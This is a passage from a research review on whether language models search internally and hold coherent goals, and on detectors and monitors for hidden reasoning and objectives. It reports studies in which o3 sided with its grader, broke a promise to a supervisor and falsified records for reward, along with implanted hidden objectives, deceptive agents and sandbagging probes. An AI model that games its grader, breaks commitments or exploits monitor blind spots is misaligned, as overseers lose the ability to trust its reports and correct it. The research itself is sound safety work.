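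Next, they fine-tuned four existing language models with COCONUT and tested them on ProsQA without the hidden steps. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. The final answer was already dominant at the first hidden step, so the models had apparently solved the puzzle while reading it and then copied the answer through the later hidden steps.

Small transformers trained from scratch with hidden steps behaved differently. On a simplified ProsQA, a two-layer model scored 94.5% with its hidden steps and 13.8% without them. Its intermediate states put most weight on the correct next item but also a substantial share on the wrong neighbours. The same pattern appeared when the model first learned to write out its reasoning.

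Width mattered more than depth. The researchers trained models of different shapes, each with about 15 million parameters. The two-layer model, whose activation vectors had 768 numbers, averaged 96.0%. A twelve-layer model with only 320 numbers per vector averaged 72.4%, and removing its hidden steps lowered that by just 2.4 points. Holding several paths in one vector presumably takes space, and a narrow network may learn another solution.

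Rizvi-Martel and colleagues attribute the failure in existing models to ordinary pretraining. They fed equal mixtures of tokens to snapshots of Pythia-1B, a language model with public checkpoints, and found that the tendency of its last layers to pick a single token grew steadily during training. Because pretraining teaches a model to choose one next word, it may leave the model poorly prepared to hold several options at once.

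In this literature, the models trained from scratch are the best candidates for parallel search, but the evidence is incomplete. Removing the hidden steps shows that the models need them, but showing that the wrong neighbours play any part in the choice would require removing those neighbours alone.

### Finding the steps a model uses

Two other studies checked whether COCONUT and CODI need their hidden steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained both on top of GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B, then made them answer before finishing their hidden steps. On ProsQA and a similar set of logic puzzles, the models rarely needed any hidden steps to reach their usual answer, while models with written reasoning needed 47% to 98% of their written steps.

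COCONUT and CODI had nevertheless outscored models without reasoning on ProsQA. To find out why, Dilgren and Wiegreffe used the same data to train models that could answer directly, after written steps or after hidden steps. On the logic puzzles, direct answers scored within 0.4 percentage points of answers with hidden steps. The advantage had come from the training examples, not from any search while answering.

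Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, added control models. One had the same staged training as COCONUT but used fixed, learned tokens instead of feeding its activations back. Another kept COCONUT's loop but mixed up the stages of its training. Each model started from GPT-2 Small and learned one task. The table gives their accuracy in percent before and after the researchers removed the hidden steps.

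| Model | ProsQA, before → after | Arithmetic, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| COCONUT | 98.0 → 97.8 | 35.7 → 7.7 |
| COCONUT with mixed-up stages | 96.0 → 91.8 | 30.8 → 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 → 80.0 | 41.8 → 25.6 |
| Fixed tokens, no loop | 95.4 → 95.6 | 26.4 → 21.4 |

The fixed-token control showed the same apparent breadth-first search as COCONUT, with the probability of the correct branch rising and uncertainty falling at each step. When the training stages were mixed up, the pattern reversed even though the loop remained. The pattern therefore seems to come from the order of training rather than from a search in the loop. A detector that looked for this pattern would have wrongly reported search in the fixed-token control, which has no loop.

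Arithmetic is a better place to study hidden steps because COCONUT and CODI depend on them there. One of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's examples involves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudoku puzzles at 5 minutes each. When they translated COCONUT's hidden states into words and numbers, the subtotals 30 and 40 appeared in that order, followed by the answer, 70.

They then searched for complete solutions of this kind among the ten most likely tokens at each hidden step. Depending on the model, they found one in 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems, compared with at most 8% when they searched for solutions taken from other problems. In these searches, the operands, the numbers that go into each sum, could come from the question. Without that allowance, the 65% to 93% range drops to between 8% and 17% for three of the four models, which mostly stored results but not operands.

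Another method works without knowing the solution beforehand. It assigns a candidate calculation to a hidden step, changes a number in the question and checks whether the decoded result changes to match. For COCONUT on GPT-2, it verified a full solution in 93% of correct answers when at least one of three checks had to succeed at each step, and in 67% when all three did. For COCONUT on the larger Llama model, the rate was up to 49 percentage points lower. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also warn that these models learned from written solutions, so a model that develops hidden reasoning during pretraining may be much harder to interpret.

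Aswal and colleagues are more sceptical about decoded numbers. The intermediate results appeared more often in the fixed-token control than in CODI, yet the control was much worse at arithmetic, so the presence of these results did not explain why CODI did better.

Activation patching between problems with different answers gave clearer results. In arithmetic, patching in all the hidden steps from one problem restored that problem's answer in COCONUT and CODI more than patching any other part the researchers tried. On ProsQA, patching the question's activations had this effect, but patching the hidden steps did not.

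Even then, the hidden steps could influence the answer, although the model did not normally need them. Aswal's team found the directions in the activations to which the model's error was most sensitive. On ProsQA, deleting those directions from COCONUT's hidden steps left accuracy intact, but greatly amplifying them changed answers more often than amplifying random directions did. A monitor that had dismissed the steps as unused might therefore be wrong on a harder task. On arithmetic, however, amplifying random directions changed about as many answers, so the experiment would have seemed more informative than it was without that comparison.

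Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*. In models of up to 8 billion parameters, they found that a simple linear map could largely recover the activations of written reasoning steps from the hidden steps. They consider the hidden steps faithful, compressed versions of that reasoning. But removing all the hidden steps changed only 10.7% of answers. Small edits to them changed up to 24.1%, though the researchers had chosen those edits to make the correct answer more likely. The edits show that changing the hidden steps can steer a model, which is useful for control, but not that the model was using them to reason in the way the map suggests.

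Looped models pose a different problem, because how well a readout works depends on their training. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applied the logit lens to three models, bypassing Huginn's closing layers. At every step of Huginn's loop, the lens's top token matched the one the model went on to write at 15–25% of positions. In Ouro, a looped model from ByteDance, the figure was 1–7% in the middle of a loop but 64–71% at the points where training had explicitly required a prediction. In Qwen, which has no loop, it never exceeded 9% in the middle layers.

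The test used only eight prompts, but the result has a likely explanation. Huginn was trained to be ready to answer after almost any number of steps, so its states stayed close to something it could output. Developers could train future looped models the same way to keep their states readable. A monitor could then read the model's current answer at each step, though not necessarily the alternatives it had rejected or the reasons.

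### Do leading models loop?

In early September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used looped layers, also called recurrent depth, in part of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues called the coverage alarmist. According to Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, they said OpenAI had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki added that the depth of computation in its frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

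Shortly after Astra's release, Raschka wrote that the model was highly likely to have loops but that OpenAI had not officially confirmed it. Pachocki's statement would also fit an ordinary transformer with up to twice as many layers. The other recent looped models Raschka describes are much smaller and openly available. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice, and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Ouro runs its 48 layers four times.

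Some safety researchers reacted strongly to the report. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt as saying that, if true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Several of the experts Kahn consulted were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. If other companies adopt and extend looping, models might eventually do most of their reasoning where nobody can read it. Raschka doubts that looping does much to hide a model's reasoning. Astra's written reasoning is somewhat harder to monitor than its predecessor's, but mostly because it is shorter and less informative, which could simply be because Astra is more capable.

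Cheaper training is a commercial reason to expect more looping. A September 2026 study that Raschka describes compared looped and ordinary models that used similar amounts of compute, at sizes of up to 54 billion parameters. It estimated that looping reduced the training compute needed for a given level of performance by about 7% to 18%. But those models ran their middle layers only twice, and Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass was not worth the extra compute. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, 2025) nevertheless presents looping as a new way to scale up reasoning, and the Huginn model can run for dozens of steps.

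If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra reuses its layers far less than Huginn, which gets 124 layers of computation from eight layers of weights. Two or four passes would let a model reuse a routine for evaluating plans, but would allow few rounds of proposing and rejecting them. Ouro and Nanbeige may therefore be closer stand-ins for Astra than Huginn is, although of the three, researchers have reported search only in Huginn.

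How a stand-in model was trained also matters. Nanbeige's developers got better results by training with the loop from the start than by adding it to a finished model. If frontier developers do the same, the negative results on fine-tuned COCONUT models may be a poor guide to what frontier systems learn. The small transformers trained from scratch, which seemed to track several paths at once, might be a better guide, even though they handle only 40 symbols and one kind of puzzle.

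## Coherent goals in present models, learned and implanted

A network that searches needs a goal. The graph transformers that may follow several paths at once get theirs from the puzzle, and a language model usually gets its task from the user. An objective detector is meant to find a goal that the model already has, whatever the task, and it is unclear whether present models have one.

A goal is coherent if a model pursues the same end in different situations and adapts its means to each. Suppose a model looks after a company's computers and has the goal of keeping one server running. It restarts the server after a crash, switches to a backup supply during a power cut, and perhaps argues against a plan to retire the machine. A model that has only learned to restart crashed servers would do nothing about the power cut or the retirement plan.

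A model can plan well without such a goal. Claude chose the word "rabbit" in advance to complete a couplet, and in the next conversation it might plan a budget. A real aim, such as pleasing the user, could underlie both plans, or both could come from a large collection of habits for dealing with requests. The planning experiments can't settle this because they examine one kind of task at a time.

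### Choices that fit one ranking

One sign of a coherent goal would be a consistent order of preference. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and made them choose one from each pair. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, because a model's answer can depend on which option comes first.

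If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking can describe its choices. A model that chose at random would form such a cycle in a quarter of all triples. These cycles became rarer as models became more capable, and the largest models formed them in less than 1% of triples.

The researchers then fitted a ranking to each model's choices, using the formula

$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right).$$

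Here μ is an outcome's average value to the model, σ² is the variance of that value, and Φ (the cumulative normal distribution) turns the result into a probability. If two averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time. The fitted rankings described larger models more accurately than smaller ones.

Probes could also predict the rankings from the activations, and did so better in larger models. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time. They also tended to value an intermediate state according to its likely outcomes. That effect disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, so the models seem to have taken some account of cause and effect.

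Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in models with scale. If so, present models already contain something that methods for detecting objectives could find. But the models' value rankings depend heavily on how researchers pose the choices. In the original study, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o consistently valued lives equally across countries once it had a neutral option. A reader reran the original experiment and got a ratio of 6.2 to 1, which fell to 1.7 to 1 when each option also stated who would die.

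The study's first author replied that the question was which piece of news the model would rather hear, so a change in wording could legitimately change the answer. He also accepted that the models have no single utility function, and said that letting them reason first brought the ratios much closer to 1. A search that used one objective across many situations would need a more stable ranking than this.

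### Rankings that do not motivate

A consistent ranking might also have no influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. They told each model that if its entry won, the sponsor would fund an outcome taken from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's ranking.

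The rankings were coherent by the usual standard and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Yet judges who could not see the promised outcome preferred the work done for a top-ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since urging them to do well raised the figure to 76.8%. The sponsor's plans also affected their work. When the sponsor supported a harmful cause, the judges preferred the models' work over work with no cause attached only 40.5% of the time.

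The models may not have believed in the sponsor, or may have learned to treat such promises as irrelevant to the quality of an essay. Even so, these rankings do not behave like goals that a model would work harder to achieve. The probes in *Utility Engineering* learned to predict answers to forced-choice questions, so they might succeed by accurately reading a ranking that has little to do with what drives the model's work.

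Choices with consequences are more informative. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models start on whatever task they chose. In one experiment, models chose between doing a set number of items and doing twice as many. The items were either tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, or creative, such as inventing metaphors. Models generally chose the shorter job more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative, and the difference was larger in more capable models.

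Another experiment had models choose which of two questions to answer. Typically, a model would choose its favourite kind of question over its least favourite at least 97% of the time. The favourites were usually questions that the researchers had written to elicit the sort of text models produce when they can write anything. All 20 models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. As in *Utility Engineering*, cyclic preferences were rarer in more capable models.

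Wang and colleagues consider many of these preferences emergent, because the training objectives do not easily explain them. For example, developers often reward models for tedious work. The preferences are also more closely tied to behaviour than rankings of imaginary outcomes are. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from a model's choices under uncertainty described its later actions much better than its stated preferences did.

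However, a stable preference could be a habit rather than a goal. A model that chooses to sort 10 words instead of 20 may have learned only to pick shorter lists. To show that it has a goal of avoiding tedium, researchers would have to remove the easy choice and see whether the model found another way to avoid the work, such as persuading the user that the sorting was unnecessary, but none of these experiments did so.

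### Mistakes that repeat

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured coherence through errors. If a capable model had the wrong goal, it should go wrong in the same direction every time. If it had no stable goal, its mistakes should be scattered. The researchers gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},\qquad \text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

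Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has an average squared error of 16, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same error, but its average answer is correct, so all the error comes from variance and its incoherence is 1.

Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family were all less coherent in this sense on questions they reasoned about for longer. This held for science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Harder questions take more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual were less consistent but about as accurate as the others.

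Model size had a less regular effect. On easy questions, the larger Qwen3 models made more consistent mistakes than the smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their mistakes were about as scattered or more so, though this trend was noisy.

In one experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained transformers of different sizes to act as optimizers. They recorded the steps of a hand-written program moving downhill on a simple mathematical landscape with one lowest point, and trained the transformers to predict those steps. Each network then followed its own predictions. Larger networks came closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues think the networks learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it over many steps.

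That would help detectors, because an objective might become readable before a model could pursue it reliably. But the researchers looked only at the networks' output. A network could predict each step from its current position without representing the lowest point as a goal, much as Leela might play good chess without a separate goal of winning.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the paper's measure of incoherence has little to do with coherence as most people understand it. Because the measure is a ratio, a model that answers 9.9 half the time and 10.1 the other half, when the correct answer is 10, gets the maximum incoherence of 1 despite always being close. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to every question is scored as perfectly coherent. RobertM also points out that a small model's bias may reflect a lack of ability rather than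 its aims.

A member of the research team agreed that the name had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. Another defended the measure, arguing that a deceptive model would consistently achieve an outcome nobody wanted, which would appear as bias. But the bias would appear only if the test included a situation in which the model acts on its own goal. The deceptive agent that Hubinger and colleagues imagined goes to the correct corner in both episodes that training can affect, so a test confined to those episodes would show no error and therefore no bias.

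The results of *The Hot Mess of AI* and *Utility Engineering* are compatible, though the papers seem to disagree about whether coherence grows with scale. A model might rank 500 outcomes consistently when each answer is a single letter, and still give scattered answers to a physics problem that takes thousands of words of reasoning. The *Hot Mess* results suggest that a preference in a short answer may be a poor guide to what a model does over a long task. They are weaker evidence about whether the model has a goal that stays fixed while its means change.

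### Learning to please the grader

Reward-seeking is a better candidate for a coherent goal, because different tasks reward different behaviour and a reward-seeking model has to work out what will score well on each one. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* gives theoretical reasons to expect such strategies to spread in varied training, and Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured whether they do in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

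A model that tries to please its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, usually behaves just like one that tries to do what its developers want. To tell these apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader by fine-tuning them on thousands of invented articles, memos and style guides that described what it rewards. They didn't put this information in the prompt because a capable model might recognise a test and act accordingly.

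In one version of the documents, the grader prefers one way of writing Python code and users prefer another. A second version reverses the two. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on each version and compared the copies:

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{r_1}{1-r_1}-\ln\frac{r_2}{1-r_2}.$$

Here r₁ and r₂ are how often the first and second copies, respectively, write code with a certain feature, such as double quotation marks. The first copy believes the grader wants this feature and the other authority does not, and the second believes the opposite. A positive result means the model follows the grader's preference over the other authority's.

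The test needed the second authority because, in an earlier version, the documents described only one authority's wishes and models attributed them to everyone. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required a certain coding style, and concluded that the leadership must want that style too.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method identified the right authority in most cases, but the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to the training, because the original model already favoured the grader and this version had learned its new goal least well. Their explanation is plausible, but it implies that researchers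 can be wrong about a goal they implanted themselves.

They then examined models from four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Models from later stages sided more with the grader, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. Their choices changed much less when other authorities conflicted, such as users and EU law, so the models had not simply become more responsive to the documents. The increase was clear on short Python problems but small and uncertain on some longer tasks.

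The same preference affected honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the job. A late stage of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finished work, and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early stage, the figures were 40% and 24%. A task that tempted the model to falsify records gave a similar result.

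If a model changes its quotation marks in one task and breaks a promise in another, both because it expects a reward, it is pursuing one goal by different means. Reinforcement learning seems to have made o3 more coherent in this way. But Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do on some kinds of task and not others. Their method also cannot show whether a model pursues reward for its own sake or to protect another goal.

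Activations also provide some evidence of reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 contained internal signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, probes could distinguish environments by how easy they were to exploit, and this distinction became clearer over training. Steering the model away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward.

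These results weaken the case for waiting. Ordinary training has already produced something like a goal in frontier models, and researchers can use interpretability tools to find traces of it and alter its effects. This goal may be unusually easy to find, though, because researchers expected it and knew which concept to search for.

### Planting a goal to find

To confirm that a goal detector works, researchers need models that they know have a particular goal. With an ordinary model, they could know this only by using a detector they already trusted. One way to avoid this circularity is to train a goal into the model.

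Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the systems that rate a language model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was that recipes containing chocolate get higher scores. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws, and it also exploited others that it had only read about. It had therefore learned a general aim of getting high ratings. Højmark and colleagues describe the method as closely related to their own.

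Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They tested its behaviour, searched the data, and used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that people can interpret. The fourth team could only send the model questions, and did not find the objective.

The audit showed that access matters, but it is less clear how much of the success came from reading the model's internals. The training data contained documents about the flaws the model exploited, so a team could learn a lot by searching for them. If a model developed a goal by accident, its training data would probably not describe that goal.

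A newer method can manage without the data. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to work as a pair. The first receives an activation h from the original model and describes it in words. The second reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training reduces the difference between the two:

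$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h-\text{AR}(z)\rVert^2\big],\qquad z\sim \text{AV}(h).$$

AV is the copy that writes the description z, and AR is the copy that reads it. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction is worse, so AV learns to include it. By the end of training, the reconstructions accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

This formula does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The researchers keep them readable by first training both copies on summaries of ordinary text and then penalising large departures from that style. The descriptions still contain false details. A description of a text about a historical dynasty might mention a king who does not appear in the text. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more reliable if it recurs across several neighbouring tokens.

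Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on a hidden objective by having AI agents use it to investigate the model from Marks's study. Agents with the descriptions were better at finding the root cause of the misbehaviour than agents without them, and some succeeded without seeing the training data. An automated test is also easier to repeat with different tools than a contest between human teams.

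The method has also helped with problems that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. The explanation was correct, although the problem was a mistaken belief about the user rather than a hidden goal.

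The researchers checked a few descriptions by editing them. For the carrot couplet, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout a description, turned both versions back into activations, and steered Opus 4.6 with the difference. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time. The descriptions therefore capture some of what affects the model's output, but are far from a complete account of its plan.

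### Traces that may make the test too easy

When a detector finds an implanted goal, its success may depend more on how the goal was implanted than on how good the detector is. Researchers usually implant a behaviour by narrow fine-tuning, which means training a finished model on many examples with the same theme. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this leaves a mark on the activations even when the model reads unrelated text.

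They took 10,000 samples of ordinary text and ran each through a model before and after fine-tuning. They looked only at the first five tokens and the middle layer, and calculated the average difference at each position j:

$$\bar\delta_j=\mathbb{E}\big[h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}-h_j^{\text{original}}\big].$$

Hardly any of the samples concern the model's special subject, so this average difference should reveal little if fine-tuning had only changed how the model responds to that subject. The researchers translated the difference into words and used it to steer the model. In a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, it produced words such as "culinary". When they steered a model that had learned to give risky financial advice and asked it for a clean joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote a pitch for high-growth stocks.

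The team studied 33 fine-tuned models, based on seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts. Six had been trained to give bad advice, which also made them misbehave more widely. Six played a game in which they gave hints about a secret word, and one had come to prefer cats after training on lists of numbers. An AI agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out what each model had learned, and another model graded the agent's answer from 1 to 5.

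| Information the agent had | Identified the general subject (2 or more) | Got most details right (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The agent did about as well in a harder comparison. For some of the models, the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with the version from before chat training, so the difference also included everything the model had learned in becoming an assistant. Fine-tuning on 40,000 documents about cakes can apparently leave stronger traces than the much broader training that turns a model into an assistant.

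Minder and colleagues think this is a kind of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions with a constant bias toward cakes. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations that lay along the difference with the corresponding part from the original model. As expected, the fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their own training documents. Two of the three models became better at predicting ordinary text, so the bias had been making them worse at it. In the third, a small Gemma model, almost any replacement was disruptive, and the result for ordinary text was unclear.

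A detector tested on such models might be detecting only this bias. It could flag a model as focused on reward models because fine-tuning had put that subject into every activation, and it would then fail on a model whose goal influenced it only when relevant. The objection is stronger because the researchers found few or no such traces after ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, and weaker traces after specialised training that was less narrow.

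The most promising remedy was to mix unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. The researchers added up to 80,000 samples of ordinary web text to 40,000 documents about a false fact. Even 4,000 samples greatly weakened the traces, and when the two kinds of text were mixed in equal amounts, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. But the models, especially a small Llama model, also believed the false facts less firmly, so some of the lost signal may have been part of what the researchers wanted to implant. Using fewer documents had the same drawback. A technique that suppresses chosen concepts during fine-tuning did not help much.

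The simplest reply to the objection is that it applies to one way of making stand-ins, and researchers can choose a better one. Minder and colleagues remain optimistic about implanted models and recommend mixing in as much unrelated text as possible while making sure the model still learns its goal. They did not examine the model from Marks's study, which had gone through a longer training process than most of theirs, so we don't know how strong its traces are, or whether it has any.

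Another reply is that developers could use the same comparison on real models, since they have copies from every stage of training. The average difference might expose a bad goal that a model learned by accident during a short, narrow phase of training. But chat training leaves weak traces, which suggests that the comparison would not reveal a goal that developed slowly over a varied reinforcement learning run, which is how o3 seems to have learned to please its grader.

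In addition, most of the 33 models had learned a fact, a subject or a style, and few had anything like a goal that they would pursue by different means. Recognising that a model was trained on text about cakes is much easier than recognising its goal. High scores on these models would therefore be weak evidence that a method can detect goals, even if the traces were gone.

### Known truth against realism

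Implanted goals are most useful for measuring how often a detector is wrong. Researchers can make ten models with different goals and ten without, hide the labels, and count the detector's correct answers. Some of the models without a goal should be trained on the same documents but never learn to act on them. If the detector reports a goal in those models, it is responding to the documents' subject matter, and the comparison would reveal this even if the traces remained.

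Learned goals are more realistic than implanted ones, but researchers have to infer them from behaviour. Højmark and colleagues' measurements partly address this problem, because a detector of reward-seeking can be checked against them. The detector should give higher readings for later stages of o3 than for earlier ones, and its readings should predict how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. OpenAI has the weights, so it could run this test. It would need to read the activations before fine-tuning the models on invented documents. Højmark and colleagues deliberately mixed no ordinary text into those documents, to make the new beliefs prominent, and training on such unmixed documents leaves strong traces in the activations.

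Even this more realistic test depends on implanted goals. The main reason to trust Højmark's method is that it usually identified the right authority in models trained to please a particular one. If those models were misleading, the measurements of o3 might be too.

Models that learn to cheat through reinforcement learning fall between those with learned goals and those with implanted ones. Researchers know what they rewarded but did not specify what the model would learn from it. Højmark's team tested two such models that other researchers had trained. In gpt-oss-120b, training to cheat increased the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. Kimi may have learned a set of tricks while gpt-oss-120b learned a more general aim, or the method may work less well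 on Kimi.

A detector for models' objectives that could tell those two explanations apart would already be useful. Outsiders can download the original versions of both models, so they could repeat the training, save copies along the way and look for the point at which separate tricks become a common goal. They would have no label to check the answer against, but they could predict how each copy would behave in a task it had never seen, with a different grader and a different way to cheat, and then run the task.

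## Which parts of a detection method carry over to a new model

A detector might report a goal in gpt-oss-120b and nothing in Kimi K2.5 because Kimi has no such goal, or because some part of the detector does not suit Kimi. Most detectors have five parts:

- a definition of the search or goal in question
- labelled examples of activations with and without it
- a place to look, such as a layer and a token position
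- a readout, such as a probe, that turns activations into a score
- a threshold above which the score counts as a detection.

Any of these can fail on a new model while the others still work.

### A goal detector for mazes

In 2023, Colognese and Jose built a simple detector that has all five parts. They tested it on maze networks of the kind Mini and colleagues had studied. One network went to the cheese, one went to the top right-hand corner, and one had random parameters.

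They counted as an objective any criterion that a network's action-selection mechanism uses, even if the mechanism consists of heuristics, so a thermostat's temperature setting would count. They predicted from this definition that if a network goes straight to the cheese, its activations should track the cheese's location, because the network must use that location. The activations need not track an object the network doesn't use.

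The detector works as follows:

1. Put the network in a maze that contains cheese and a red gem, let it take one step, and record its activations. Repeat this 1,500 times.
2. Train probes to predict the location of the cheese, and others to predict the location of the gem.
3. Compare the probes' scores in the middle and later layers, where the network probably chooses its actions.
4. If the gem scores higher than the cheese, conclude that the network has the wrong goal and shut it down.

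The cheese scored higher in the cheese-seeking network, so the detector identified that network's goal correctly. But a network that avoided cheese would have to track it just as closely, so the detector could not distinguish the two. It also could not detect the goal of reaching the top right-hand corner, because all the networks tracked that corner, whether or not they went there. The detector could only choose between goals that the researchers had listed beforehand.

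The probe scores had to be compared with care, because the gem was harder than the cheese for a probe to locate even in the input image. Probes could also find the cheese to some extent in the random network, because the image passes through its layers. The more useful result was that probes found the gem about as well in the cheese-seeking network as in the random one, which suggests that training had not taught the cheese-seeking network to use the gem.

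Colognese and Jose built this method to show how a theory of objectives could be turned into a detector, and they did not expect it to work robustly on future agents. They propose more broadly to start from properties that every objective must have, whatever the architecture, and then scan a network for structures with those properties. Researchers could rule out any structure that lacks a necessary property, and could identify an objective by finding a structure with a sufficient set of properties.

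This is an attractive way to prepare for systems that do not exist yet, but the properties Colognese and Jose used were too weak. They required that an objective contain information about the target and that the network use that information to select actions. The mouse's location also meets the second condition, as does any other part of the network's representation of the maze that helps it choose a path. Colognese and Jose also had no method for finding the action-selection mechanism, so they guessed which layers contained it. In a network that searches, finding that mechanism would require finding the search first.

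### When the definition or the examples do not fit

An earlier attempt failed because of how it defined the goal. The post *Trying to isolate objectives* describes training a small agent on one reward until it knew its environment well, then training it on a different reward. If only the goal had changed in the second stage, the change in the network's weights should have shown where the goal was. To test this, the researcher subtracted the change from the weights and briefly retrained the agent to restore its abilities. The agent should then have tended to avoid the second reward, but it did not.

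The method assumed that the agent works out what to do from a goal and a model of the world. If the agent instead stores its behaviour directly in its weights, new training changes that behaviour along with any goal. The post suggests two other ways a network might lack the kind of objective the researcher was looking for. It might contain only a pointer to something in the environment that determines what it pursues, or it might have many heuristics that activate in different situations. One commenter thought most toy models would likely end up with such heuristics.

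A detector developed on small agents might pick up whatever their heuristics respond to. If researchers then use it on a larger agent that searches for ways to achieve a single goal, the detector might still give high scores, but those scores would no longer mean the same thing.

Labelled examples can also fail when the definition is sound, even on the same model. Researchers usually measure this with the AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one:

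$$\text{AUC}=P\big(s(x_+)>s(x_-)\big).$$

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tested deception probes in situations that differed from their training examples. In two situations involving insider trading, the AUC was 0.874 and 0.706, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, it was only 0.606. Yet new probes trained on examples from each situation reached between 0.869 and 0.950. The activations contained the necessary information in all three cases, but the probe had learned the wrong direction from its original examples.

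A probe trained on examples of search could fail in the same way. If the examples all came from chess puzzles, the probe might learn to recognise forced checkmates instead of search. If they came from models with implanted goals, it might learn to recognise the traces of narrow fine-tuning that Minder and colleagues found.

### Two tests for a planned rhyme

Studies of rhyming couplets show how a detector can fail when it is applied in the wrong place. Lindsey and colleagues found the planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the line break, the token between the two lines. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for planned rhymes in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They used probes to find where the models represented the rhyme and activation patching to find where they used it.

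For the probes, the researchers had Claude write 1,200 couplets on varied subjects and removed the second lines. Each model then wrote its own second lines while they recorded its activations. They trained probes on 1,000 of the couplets to predict the rhyming word from the activations at one layer and one position, and tested the probes on the other 200.

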